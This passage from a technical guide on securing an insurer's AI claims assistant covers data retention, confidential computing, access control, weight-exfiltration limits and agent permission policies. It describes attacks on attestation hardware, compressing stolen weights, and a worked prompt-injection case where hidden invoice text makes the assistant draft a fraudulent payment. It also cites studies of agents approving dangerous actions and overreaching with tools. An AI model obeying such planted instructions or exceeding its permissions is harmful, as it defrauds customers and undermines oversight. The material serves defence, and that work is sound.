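Until then, OpenAI had removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the models, unless a customer had a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. OpenAI objected that the demand broke its promises to users and would do little to resolve the lawsuit. OpenAI stored the data in a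 separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that a new order on 9 October 2025 ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data, effective 26 September. OpenAI said in its 22 October update that it would still keep a limited set of the data already saved from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

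The court also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a de-identified sample of 20 million older ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court's orders reflect a growing tension between openness about AI systems and data privacy, which courts are trying to balance.

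A judge can therefore override a 30-day deletion promise overnight. The insurer needs to be able to stop scheduled key destruction for particular customers or dates, because otherwise it may have to stop all of it. The order did not affect data that OpenAI had never stored.

### Confidential computing

Encrypting stored records does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it. The model can only process decrypted text, so an administrator with enough access to the server could read the prompt from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in an enclave or similarly protected hardware.

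Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, is a large deployed example. Apple described the design in June 2024, and a request goes through four steps:

1. **Attestation.** When a server starts, its hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. Apple publishes the measurements of every production version in an append-only public log. The user's device refuses any server whose software is not in that log.
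2. **Key release.** The device encrypts the request with a fresh key, then encrypts that key so that only the servers it has checked can recover it. The matching private keys never leave the servers' security chips. A relay run by another company forwards the request, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
3. **Processing.** One of the chosen servers decrypts the request and runs the model. The software has no remote login for administrators, and its logging tools can send out only fields that Apple specified in advance.
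4. **Deletion.** The server deletes the request and the answer once it has replied. It also creates new disk-encryption keys at every restart and does not save the old ones, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

Other services also use the second step to protect the model. The owner encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a server that has passed attestation. The slowdown can be modest. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured less than 7% for typical language-model requests and almost none for the largest models.

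Attestation identifies the program but doesn't establish that it handles data safely. If the approved version writes every prompt to a file, the hardware will still confirm that the approved version is running. Outsiders therefore have to inspect the software. Apple publishes its server software for this purpose and offers rewards of up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. Protection also ends when data leaves the server, so a claims assistant that sends a customer's details to an outside search tool exposes them as it would without this protection.

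Three physical attacks published in October 2025 weakened the guarantee for Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware. These chips encrypt data in memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can watch the traffic between the processor and its memory using an interposer, a small circuit board that plugs in between a memory module and its socket. The attacker can then recognise repeated values and eventually work out secrets.

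- Battering RAM, from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven, used a board that cost about $50 to redirect memory addresses on servers with older DDR4 memory.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an attestation key from an Intel server, also with DDR4 memory.
- TEE.fail, from largely the same group, extended this to the newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used forged attestations to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

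A stolen attestation key undermines the first step, on which the others depend. The attacker can run any software on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that the software is the approved version. Users' devices would then send the attacker prompts that the attacker can decrypt. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine.

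Despite that exclusion, a customer who rents servers from a large cloud company still gets useful protection against a remote intruder and most of the company's staff. But an insurer that runs servers in its own building has the physical access these attacks need, so a regulator should give its attestations less weight. Interposers are harder to use against Apple's chips, which have no memory socket because the memory is in the same package as the processor. Attackers may not need physical access, however. StackWarp, which researchers at the German security institute CISPA published in January 2026, let someone who controlled the host software on an AMD server interfere with a protected program. AMD could fix that flaw with an update, whereas fixing a weakness in how the chip encrypts memory generally requires new hardware.

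### Keeping no prompts

An operator can avoid most of these risks by not storing prompts or outputs. OpenAI keeps ordinary API logs for 30 days, but it does not log inputs or outputs for businesses on its zero-retention terms. The 2025 court order is the best evidence that this works, because OpenAI had nothing to preserve for those customers. Someone who broke into the log server would not find their prompts or outputs either.

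The main argument for keeping prompts is that some misuse is visible only afterwards. A program that checks each call as it arrives and then discards it may never flag a handler who looks up one neighbour a week. Investigators who learn of the first case in June will want to search the previous five months. They also need the text to clear people, since a suspicious series of lookups may turn out to have been ordinary work. OpenAI's review of its agents depended on such records. Digital Trends reports that the number of known incidents kept growing as investigators worked through internal logs.

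Even zero retention has had exceptions. According to OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, the company scanned images for child sexual abuse material and kept suspected cases for human review, regardless of the customer's terms. Customers who expect nothing to be kept should check for such clauses.

If the insurer rented a model instead of hosting its own, it could keep the full log itself and require the supplier to retain nothing. The supplier would then find it harder to detect customers who use the model for crime, because each customer would hold the only record of its own behaviour. Suppliers therefore have reason to offer these terms only to customers they have vetted.

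The insurer can also vary how long it keeps the text. Suppose it destroys the keys to most records after 30 days but keeps the keys for the one call in ten that leads to a draft payment, a refusal or an alert. After 183 days it would have about 9 million readable records instead of 36.6 million, and it could still answer the August complaint about a payment in March. The fields outside the encryption, such as the time and the model version, could stay for the full period, although the insurer would have to check that they satisfy any legal minimum for logs. A slow series of lookups that never led to a payment would leave only those fields after the first month, so they should include the claim number as a MAC.

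### Disputes over unpublished research

In autumn 2026, two groups of researchers asked whether AI companies had benefited from unpublished work the researchers had entered into the companies' models.

The first dispute concerned the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used several models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, in a personal collaboration. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the related Navier–Stokes problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster said all the pair's drafts had gone into Codex. On a call, Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. They replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question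 about training. Buckmaster accused nobody and did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was released. It also pointed out that the proofs differ significantly. For example, its agents had solved the simpler Euler equations without an outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had used one. OpenAI thought it unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web.

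A day after publication, OpenAI gave a stronger denial, telling The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. That period includes the pair's main advance in August but not their earlier drafts. The type of account also matters, because OpenAI excludes business data from training by default. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that it was unclear whether Buckmaster had a consumer or a business account.

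Anthropic faced a similar question two weeks later. On 23 September it announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery with only high-level direction from company scientists. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that colleagues there had studied the same enzymes for four years and had regularly used Claude for the past three. Mestre's private account contained dissertation drafts and analyses that described the enzymes.

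Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. It also said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and its molecular biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Since autumn 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed training on chats from users who permit it, so Anthropic was describing what it had done, not what its terms forbade. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre considers it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction shaped the search more than the announcement suggested.

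Outsiders cannot check any of these denials, and nothing in the public evidence contradicts them. A tamper-evident record of staff access would make them partly checkable. The transcript store would log each read with the employee, account, time and reason, and a witness would keep the latest hash. An auditor could then check whether the biology team had read transcripts from Mestre's account. Google Cloud already gives some customers this kind of log, called Access Transparency.

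As before, the log may be incomplete. If an engineer can copy the database directly, an absence of entries is weak evidence that nobody read the transcripts. The evidence is much stronger if the transcripts are encrypted and the only way to get a key is through a program that logs the request first. An auditor could use attestation to confirm that this program was running, although the physical attacks described above could undermine that check. The auditor would also have to check backups and other copies of the transcripts.

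A record of staff access would reveal little about training. A training job may read millions of conversations at once, so the log would contain one entry for the job rather than one for each user. De-identification makes this worse by removing the link between a conversation and its author. Without that link, a company may be unable to tell a user whether their drafts were in the training set.

Before removing identities from its training data, a company could make a separate list of the accounts whose data entered each training set. It could replace each account with a keyed code, sort the codes, build a Merkle tree over them and give the root to a witness. Suppose a researcher's code is 1052. The company could prove that the code is absent by showing that 1041 and 1077 are adjacent in the tree, since 1052 would have to come between them. An auditor would still need to confirm that the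 company had built the list honestly and that the actual training files matched it.

Some influences would leave no trace in these records. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. A rumour that a problem has been solved is useful in itself, and people can pass it on without opening a transcript. A log of reads also cannot show whether someone who saw a draft took the idea from it or had already thought of it.

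Checking Mestre's preferred explanation requires a different record, the instructions that Anthropic's scientists gave their agents. The scientists did not include their exact prompts in their report, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used.

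## Limiting access to the model, its weights and its settings

A log of who opened customers' transcripts is far easier to audit if only five people can open them. The insurer should therefore decide who holds each important access right before deciding how to enforce the limits. In the table below, every number except the 3,000 accounts is invented.

| Right | Who holds it | Conditions | Never together with |
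|---|---|---|---|
| Call the model | 3,000 staff accounts | Through the gateway only | Administering the log |
| Change the system prompt | Four prompt editors | A second person approves each version | Approving one's own change; administering the log |
| Replace the model | A release program, started by one of three engineers | A second engineer approves; the file's hash matches the tested version | Approving one's own release; administering the log |
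| Read transcripts | Five investigators | One case at a time, with a written reason | Administering the log |
| Read the weights | The model server; no person by default | Two people approve any exception, which lasts a few hours | Changing the limit on outbound traffic; administering the log |
| Administer the log | Two log administrators | No keys to the encrypted text | Any other right in the table |

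There are 15 ways for one person to hold two of the six rights. The five that include log administration are the most dangerous, because they remove the separation of duties that protects the log. Most of the other ten are tolerable in a small company. For example, an engineer who releases models could also edit prompts, as long as somebody else approves both the releases and the edits. The assistant also has an account, with its own limits on the tools it may use.

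Actual permissions tend to drift from the table of intended ones. A prompt editor who moves to the investigations team may keep their old permissions, and an administrator who grants permissions can add one to their own account. A program should compare the table with the actual permissions every night, and somebody outside the administrators' team should review the differences.

### Stolen keys and short-lived credentials

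A program usually calls a rented model by sending an API key, a long string, with every request. Anyone who copies the key can run the model, and the key's owner pays. Thieves find keys in published code, in settings files and on servers with unpatched flaws.

In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who had taken cloud credentials from a server with an outdated web framework and used them to look for language models that the victim's account could run. They tested each model with a deliberately invalid request, which produced an error message showing whether the account had access, without running the model. They also checked whether the victim had turned on prompt logging. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The attackers could resell the access through a relay server, which lets buyers use the model without seeing the keys.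 In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of doing this with its customers' keys and of selling tools to bypass the models' safety filters.

If a key stays valid for a year, a thief could use it for up to that long. The insurer's gateway could instead issue each handler a token that lasts 15 minutes and renew it while the handler is logged in. A token copied at noon would then stop working by 12:15. An intruder who controls the handler's laptop could still renew the token, but a daily limit on calls would help. The average account makes 67 calls a day, so a limit of 500 would rarely affect legitimate work.

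Short-lived tokens make all 3,000 accounts depend on the service that issues them. If it fails for more than 15 minutes, nobody can use the assistant. One-hour tokens would let people keep working through a longer failure, but they would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

Programs need credentials as well. Developers often give a program a fixed password in a settings file, which rarely changes and ends up in backups. A better arrangement is for the platform that starts the program to certify the program's identity. For example, when the platform starts version 12 of the harness on machine 4, it signs a certificate that records this and expires after an hour. The payment system checks the signature, and there is no stored password to steal. SPIFFE, an open standard, works roughly this way. Most of the work comes at the start, when the insurer has to list every program that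 connects to another. Some older software accepts only a fixed password, which the insurer then has to store securely and change on a schedule.

Access to every model has to require these credentials, including models that outsiders are not supposed to know about. In 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted. Tom's Hardware reports that they learned the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, and used those formats to guess the model's online location. A hard-to-guess address is weak protection because nobody can tell how many people already know the naming pattern.

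### Approval by two people and emergency access

The riskiest actions should require more than one valid credential. NIST's dual authorisation control requires two authorised people to approve a command before it runs, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes this control for operations on the most advanced models' weights and on the keys that protect them, and allows two ways to enforce it.

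The usual way to require two people is a workflow program that holds a command until a second person approves it, but whoever administers the program may be able to approve their own requests. The other way is to split the key that unlocks the weights. The insurer picks a random value *a*, computes *b* = *k* ⊕ *a* from the key *k*, and gives *a* and *b* to different people. Neither value alone reveals anything about *k*, and combining them by XOR restores it. The restored key should exist only inside a security chip, because otherwise the person at the machine could copy it and act alone next time.

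The time spent on reviews depends on how often people need approval. If the insurer changes its prompt five times a week and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 75 minutes a week. Requiring a second person to approve access to every transcript would take much longer and probably protect less, since someone who sees a hundred requests a day soon approves them without reading.

NIST also warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. Suppose the assistant starts drafting duplicate payments at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when the second approver is asleep. The simplest solution is to let any engineer on duty switch the assistant off or restore the last approved prompt without a second approval. Neither action gives the engineer any new power over claims.

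Other emergencies need a special "break-glass" account. Its hardware key sits in a sealed envelope in a safe. Logging in alerts the security team at once, the rights expire after an hour, and someone else reviews every action on the next working day. The account should have no rights over the log. It should also work without the ordinary login service, since the emergency may be that service failing. Staff have to practise using the account, perhaps twice a year. If they open the envelope every month for routine work, the normal approval process is too slow.

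### The change to Grok's system prompt

For several hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed the problem, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The next day xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its code review for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident".

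xAI announced three measures, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The public account comes almost entirely from xAI. As heise online points out, the company did not explain how an unauthorised person had access to the prompt or why nobody noticed at first. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Two such changes in about three months suggest that the review was a rule employees were expected to follow and that the software did not enforce it.

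The second measure is the most important, provided that software enforces it. At the insurer, only the release program should be able to change the stored prompt, and it should accept a new version only if two people have signed it. The harness should check those signatures again when it loads the prompt. Each call's record includes the prompt's hash, so a separate program can check that hash against the list of approved versions and raise an alarm if it doesn't match. At 2.3 calls a second, an unapproved prompt would usually set off the alarm within a second or so.

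Publishing the prompt is a weaker control. Outsiders can read Grok's prompt on GitHub but cannot confirm that Grok is running it, and an employee could edit the prompt directly on a server without changing the published copy. The insurer has a good reason not to publish its prompt, which contains the rules for approving claims, but it could give its outside witness the hash of each version. A monitoring team is also useful, but it can only respond once users have seen the bad answers.

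Two people can also approve a bad prompt by mistake. The insurer should test each new version on a few hundred old claims and then on 1% of live calls, or 2,000 a day, before using it on every call. This delays an ordinary change by about a day.

The same checks suit the program that replaces the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes extra reviews, mandatory signatures on code changes and named owners for the most sensitive code. The company uses Claude to help review routine changes so these rules don't slow its engineers much.

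### RAND's security levels and what laboratories do

Weights need stricter limits than prompts, because an operator can restore an altered prompt in minutes but cannot take back stolen weights.

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, set out five security levels that many later proposals use. Each level describes the attackers that a system should usually be able to stop. Their report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

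| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the weights are a top priority |

The insurer might aim for SL3, because its most likely thieves are employees and criminals. The developers of the most advanced models have to consider the last two levels.

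Anthropic's May 2025 account describes the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. To access the weights, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic had also put preliminary limits on the data that could leave the systems holding the weights. These measures were among more than 100 new controls. The company had 5.2% of its employees working on security or related tasks.

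Anthropic says these measures do not cover some attackers, including state programmes that target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The two-person rule applies to these insiders and should make theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop them.

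The 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers the attackers that Anthropic left out. It assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in isolated enclosures on a network with no outside connections, where only tested and signed code could run. Two cleared people would have to be present in any room with access to the protected network. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief as contributors, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft is a plan for 2028 or 2029 and does not show how laboratories protect their weights now.

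### Limits on outbound traffic

Weights are very large files, which makes them slow to steal over a network. If data can leave the network at 10 megabytes a second, stealing one terabyte takes about 28 hours. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes about 12 days.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains why such a limit is attractive. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they broke in. Anthropic says introducing its limits also made it work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which made it better at detecting intruders.

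A thief can transfer a model's weights faster by compressing them first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model about 16 times and recovered nearly all its performance with some retraining. They expect larger models to compress at least as well.

| Limit | One terabyte | The same weights, compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
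| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 17 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 7 days |

The insurer could use the lowest limit. Its assistant sends 800 megabytes of answers a day, or 22 kilobytes a second if every call falls within ten working hours. Sending the log records from the same server adds about 56 kilobytes a second. The average total of 78 kilobytes a second is under the limit, although some answers would arrive a little late in a busy minute. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so it doesn't slow the delivery of new versions of the model.

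A large public service has much less room to restrict outgoing data. If 100 million people a day each receive 20 kilobytes of text, 2 terabytes leave every day, and a limit that allows this would also let a terabyte of weights out in half a day. Thiergart and colleagues state that such limits depend on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest reducing this traffic, for instance by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the text and letting the most capable model give only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full reply.

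If software on the model server limits how fast data can leave, someone who controls the server can switch that limit off, so Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it. Whoever administers that hardware should have no access to the weights. The limit must cover the combined output of all the servers, because a thief could take 10 megabytes a second from ten servers that may each send 1. It must also apply to backups, monitoring tools and remote-administration links.

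Limiting access to a model's weights does not protect them if unrestricted copies exist elsewhere. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that some AI developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. An employee can also carry a disk out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues would restrict weights to a single facility for each enclosure and use encrypted disks under guard for larger transfers. They acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

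A limit on transfer speed only delays a theft, so somebody has to notice it before the transfer finishes. If the limit is 1 megabyte a second, a patient thief might use half that speed and take 23 days to send a terabyte. The insurer should therefore add up the traffic to each destination over weeks as well as watch for sudden bursts. Some of the stolen data may also look like legitimate traffic, because an attacker can hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defense meant to counter this method.

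### Linwei Ding's copying at Google

Traffic limits do little to protect smaller secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential documents on the chips, networking and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. Even under the insurer's lowest limit, a thousand files of 100 kilobytes each would take 17 minutes to transfer.

Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. The indictment describes how he copied material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google's data-loss prevention system, software that looks for confidential material leaving the network, did not catch these uploads.

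TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that Google also required two-factor login, identified each device, logged file transfers and restricted the sensitive information to a subset of employees. At trial, Ding's defence argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate, because a subset of a company with well over 100,000 employees can still be thousands of people. Ding's job gave him legitimate access to this kind of material, so tighter permissions might have reduced what he took without preventing the theft.

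Google became suspicious after Ding uploaded more files to another personal account on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. He was in China that day. According to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024), a colleague was scanning his badge at a Google office to make it look as if he were there. Ding resigned on 26 December.

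Three days later, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had presented himself to investors as the head of a start-up. They reviewed the activity logs from his laptop and found that he had uploaded hundreds of files, according to The Wire China. Google locked the laptop, and security-camera footage revealed the trick with the badge. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

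Google's logs therefore provided evidence of the uploads but did not trigger an alert, and investigators found the first upload 19 months after it happened. On 2 December they had a reason to search his earlier activity, but public accounts suggest that they did so only after the tip. An operator can search a person's older records as soon as one suspicious transfer appears, and can block uploads from work laptops to personal accounts.

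A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he received a sentence of one day less than 12 months on the remaining counts. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

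RAND has since extended its work on weights to this kind of knowledge. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that research methods, unlike weights, are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that someone can pass on part of them in a short conversation.

### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Its staff had spent a few days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents to attack business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's most advanced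 models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it had cut off access the same day. Inc. Russia, which summarises The Washington Post's report, adds that Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

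The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Each has an interest in its version, because Cathedral sells security services to the US government and companies, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) quotes him as saying that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

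The separation between business systems and weights seems to have held, but this was a weak test of it. The published accounts don't show that Cathedral tried to reach the weights, and the claim that it didn't reach them comes from Anthropic. The alarm came too late to protect the salaries and messages. In July, three researchers from another security company, Hacktron AI, had got further into OpenAI. Infobae reports that they started with a malicious image on its public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI use.

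The insurer's access table should have rows for outside software as well as people. A sales program that can read the staff calendar, or a meeting tool that stores transcripts, often holds a credential that never expires and grants more rights than the software needs. The insurer can give each program its own short-lived identity and remove any right the program hasn't used for 90 days. The insurer should also keep discussions of the assistant's weaknesses out of general chat channels, because an intruder who reads them learns where to attack next.

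## Limiting what an AI agent may do

The claims assistant has an account too, and its permissions are harder to set than a claims handler's. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that users usually give an agent authority before its plan is complete, because the agent picks its later steps after reading the results of earlier ones. An operator who can't predict the steps tends to grant everything the agent might need, which is often the user's full authority. The agent then holds that authority while it reads documents written by outsiders.

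Agents also tend to use more power than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

Telling a model to be careful does not reliably prevent dangerous actions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told claude-opus-5, gpt-6-astra and deepseek-v4.1-flash to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. The scoring is strict, because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve itself. But that does less to explain why the five runs of a case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

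### The confused deputy

Suppose the plumber's invoice in the burst-pipe claim contains an instruction, hidden in white text, for the claims system to pay a further £4,000 to the plumber's own account. The handler asks the assistant to check the claim and draft the payment. The assistant follows the hidden instruction and drafts both payments. The payment system accepts the extra draft because the assistant may draft payments up to £5,000, even though the plumber has no right to draft payments and the handler never asked for this one.

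The confused deputy problem can also arise when an outsider, rather than a handler, uses the assistant's authority. In 1988, Norm Hardy described the problem using the example of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. When a user told it to save its output under the name of the billing file in that directory, it overwrote the billing records. The system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and it didn't check on whose behalf the compiler was writing.

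Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit, which are common software for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorised. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker.

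Better models reduce the danger but do not remove it. In a related test, Mellafe Zuvic presented malicious instructions as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

### A policy for the claims assistant

The most direct remedy is to check the contents of every call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. The checker applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and refuses any call that matches no rule. A policy for the burst-pipe request could be this short:

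| Rule | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbid | Change bank details | Always |
| 2. Allow | Read claim documents | The claim is C-58113 |
| 3. Allow | Draft payment | The claim is C-58113, the account is the policyholder's verified account, and the amount is more than £0 and at most £5,000 |

The assistant first proposes a payment of £400 to the policyholder for claim C-58113. Rule 1 covers a different tool, and the call meets all the conditions of rule 3, so the checker passes it to the payment system. A clerk still has to release the money.

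The assistant then proposes paying £4,000 into the plumber's account. The claim number is right and the amount is under the limit, but the account is wrong, so rule 3 does not apply. No other rule covers the call, so the checker refuses it. The model receives an error message and can finish the legitimate work, and the refusal goes into the audit log.

The verified account number has to come from the customer database. If a model copied it from the claim documents, the number the checker compares against could come from the invoice itself. Mellafe Zuvic therefore allows no model output in the policy of ScopeGate, a similar checker. ScopeGate also requires a unique key for each payment so the payment system can recognise a repeated request.

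A small error in a rule can make it ineffective. An early version of ScopeGate accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount, because that value never counts as greater than a limit. Rule 3 avoids this by requiring the amount to be within a range.

The access policy does not stop a hidden instruction that raises the policyholder's own payment from £400 to £4,000, because the account is correct and the amount is permitted. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot prevent attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The clerk therefore still has to compare the amount with the damage.

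Nobody could write a new policy by hand for each of 200,000 calls a day. In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and proposes changes as the task proceeds. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies. A change that would allow no new calls takes effect automatically. Any other change needs a person's approval. If the invoice led the model to propose adding the plumber's account to rule 3, the solver would detect that the change allows new calls.

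### The smallest set of permissions

Many office services do not offer permissions as fine-grained as rule 3. They group their functions into scopes, such as "read email", and a user grants a program one or more of them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes the smallest set of scopes that covers an agent's plan and prompts the user to approve any the agent does not already have.

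MiniScope selects permission scopes that cover every planned call while minimising the total number of functions opened, added up across the selected scopes. Suppose the assistant needs to read a claim and a policy. One scope includes the claim and opens four functions, another includes the policy and opens three, and a broader scope includes both and opens five. MiniScope would select the broader scope because the two narrower ones open seven functions in total.

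Zhu and colleagues applied this to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 functions, including deleting email, although its advertised read-only features needed only 32. The researchers also asked five language models to choose the scopes. The three commercial models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20% to 34%.

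Counting functions is a crude measure of danger, since deleting a mailbox counts the same as listing its folders. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the smallest set of permissions is unique. MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. If the assistant plans to send a claim to an outside analysis service when it could read the file locally, MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for that more intrusive plan. Zhou and Zhang argue that the agent should compare plans before anyone grants permissions.

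MiniScope would not stop the payment to the plumber, because a scope for drafting payments covers every account.

### Labels on agents and data

SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), limits what an agent may do based on what has happened earlier in the task. It labels each tool by what the tool acts on, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. It also labels agents and document databases, and builds a graph of the information passing between them. One of its policies blocks any path from an untrusted external source to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change.

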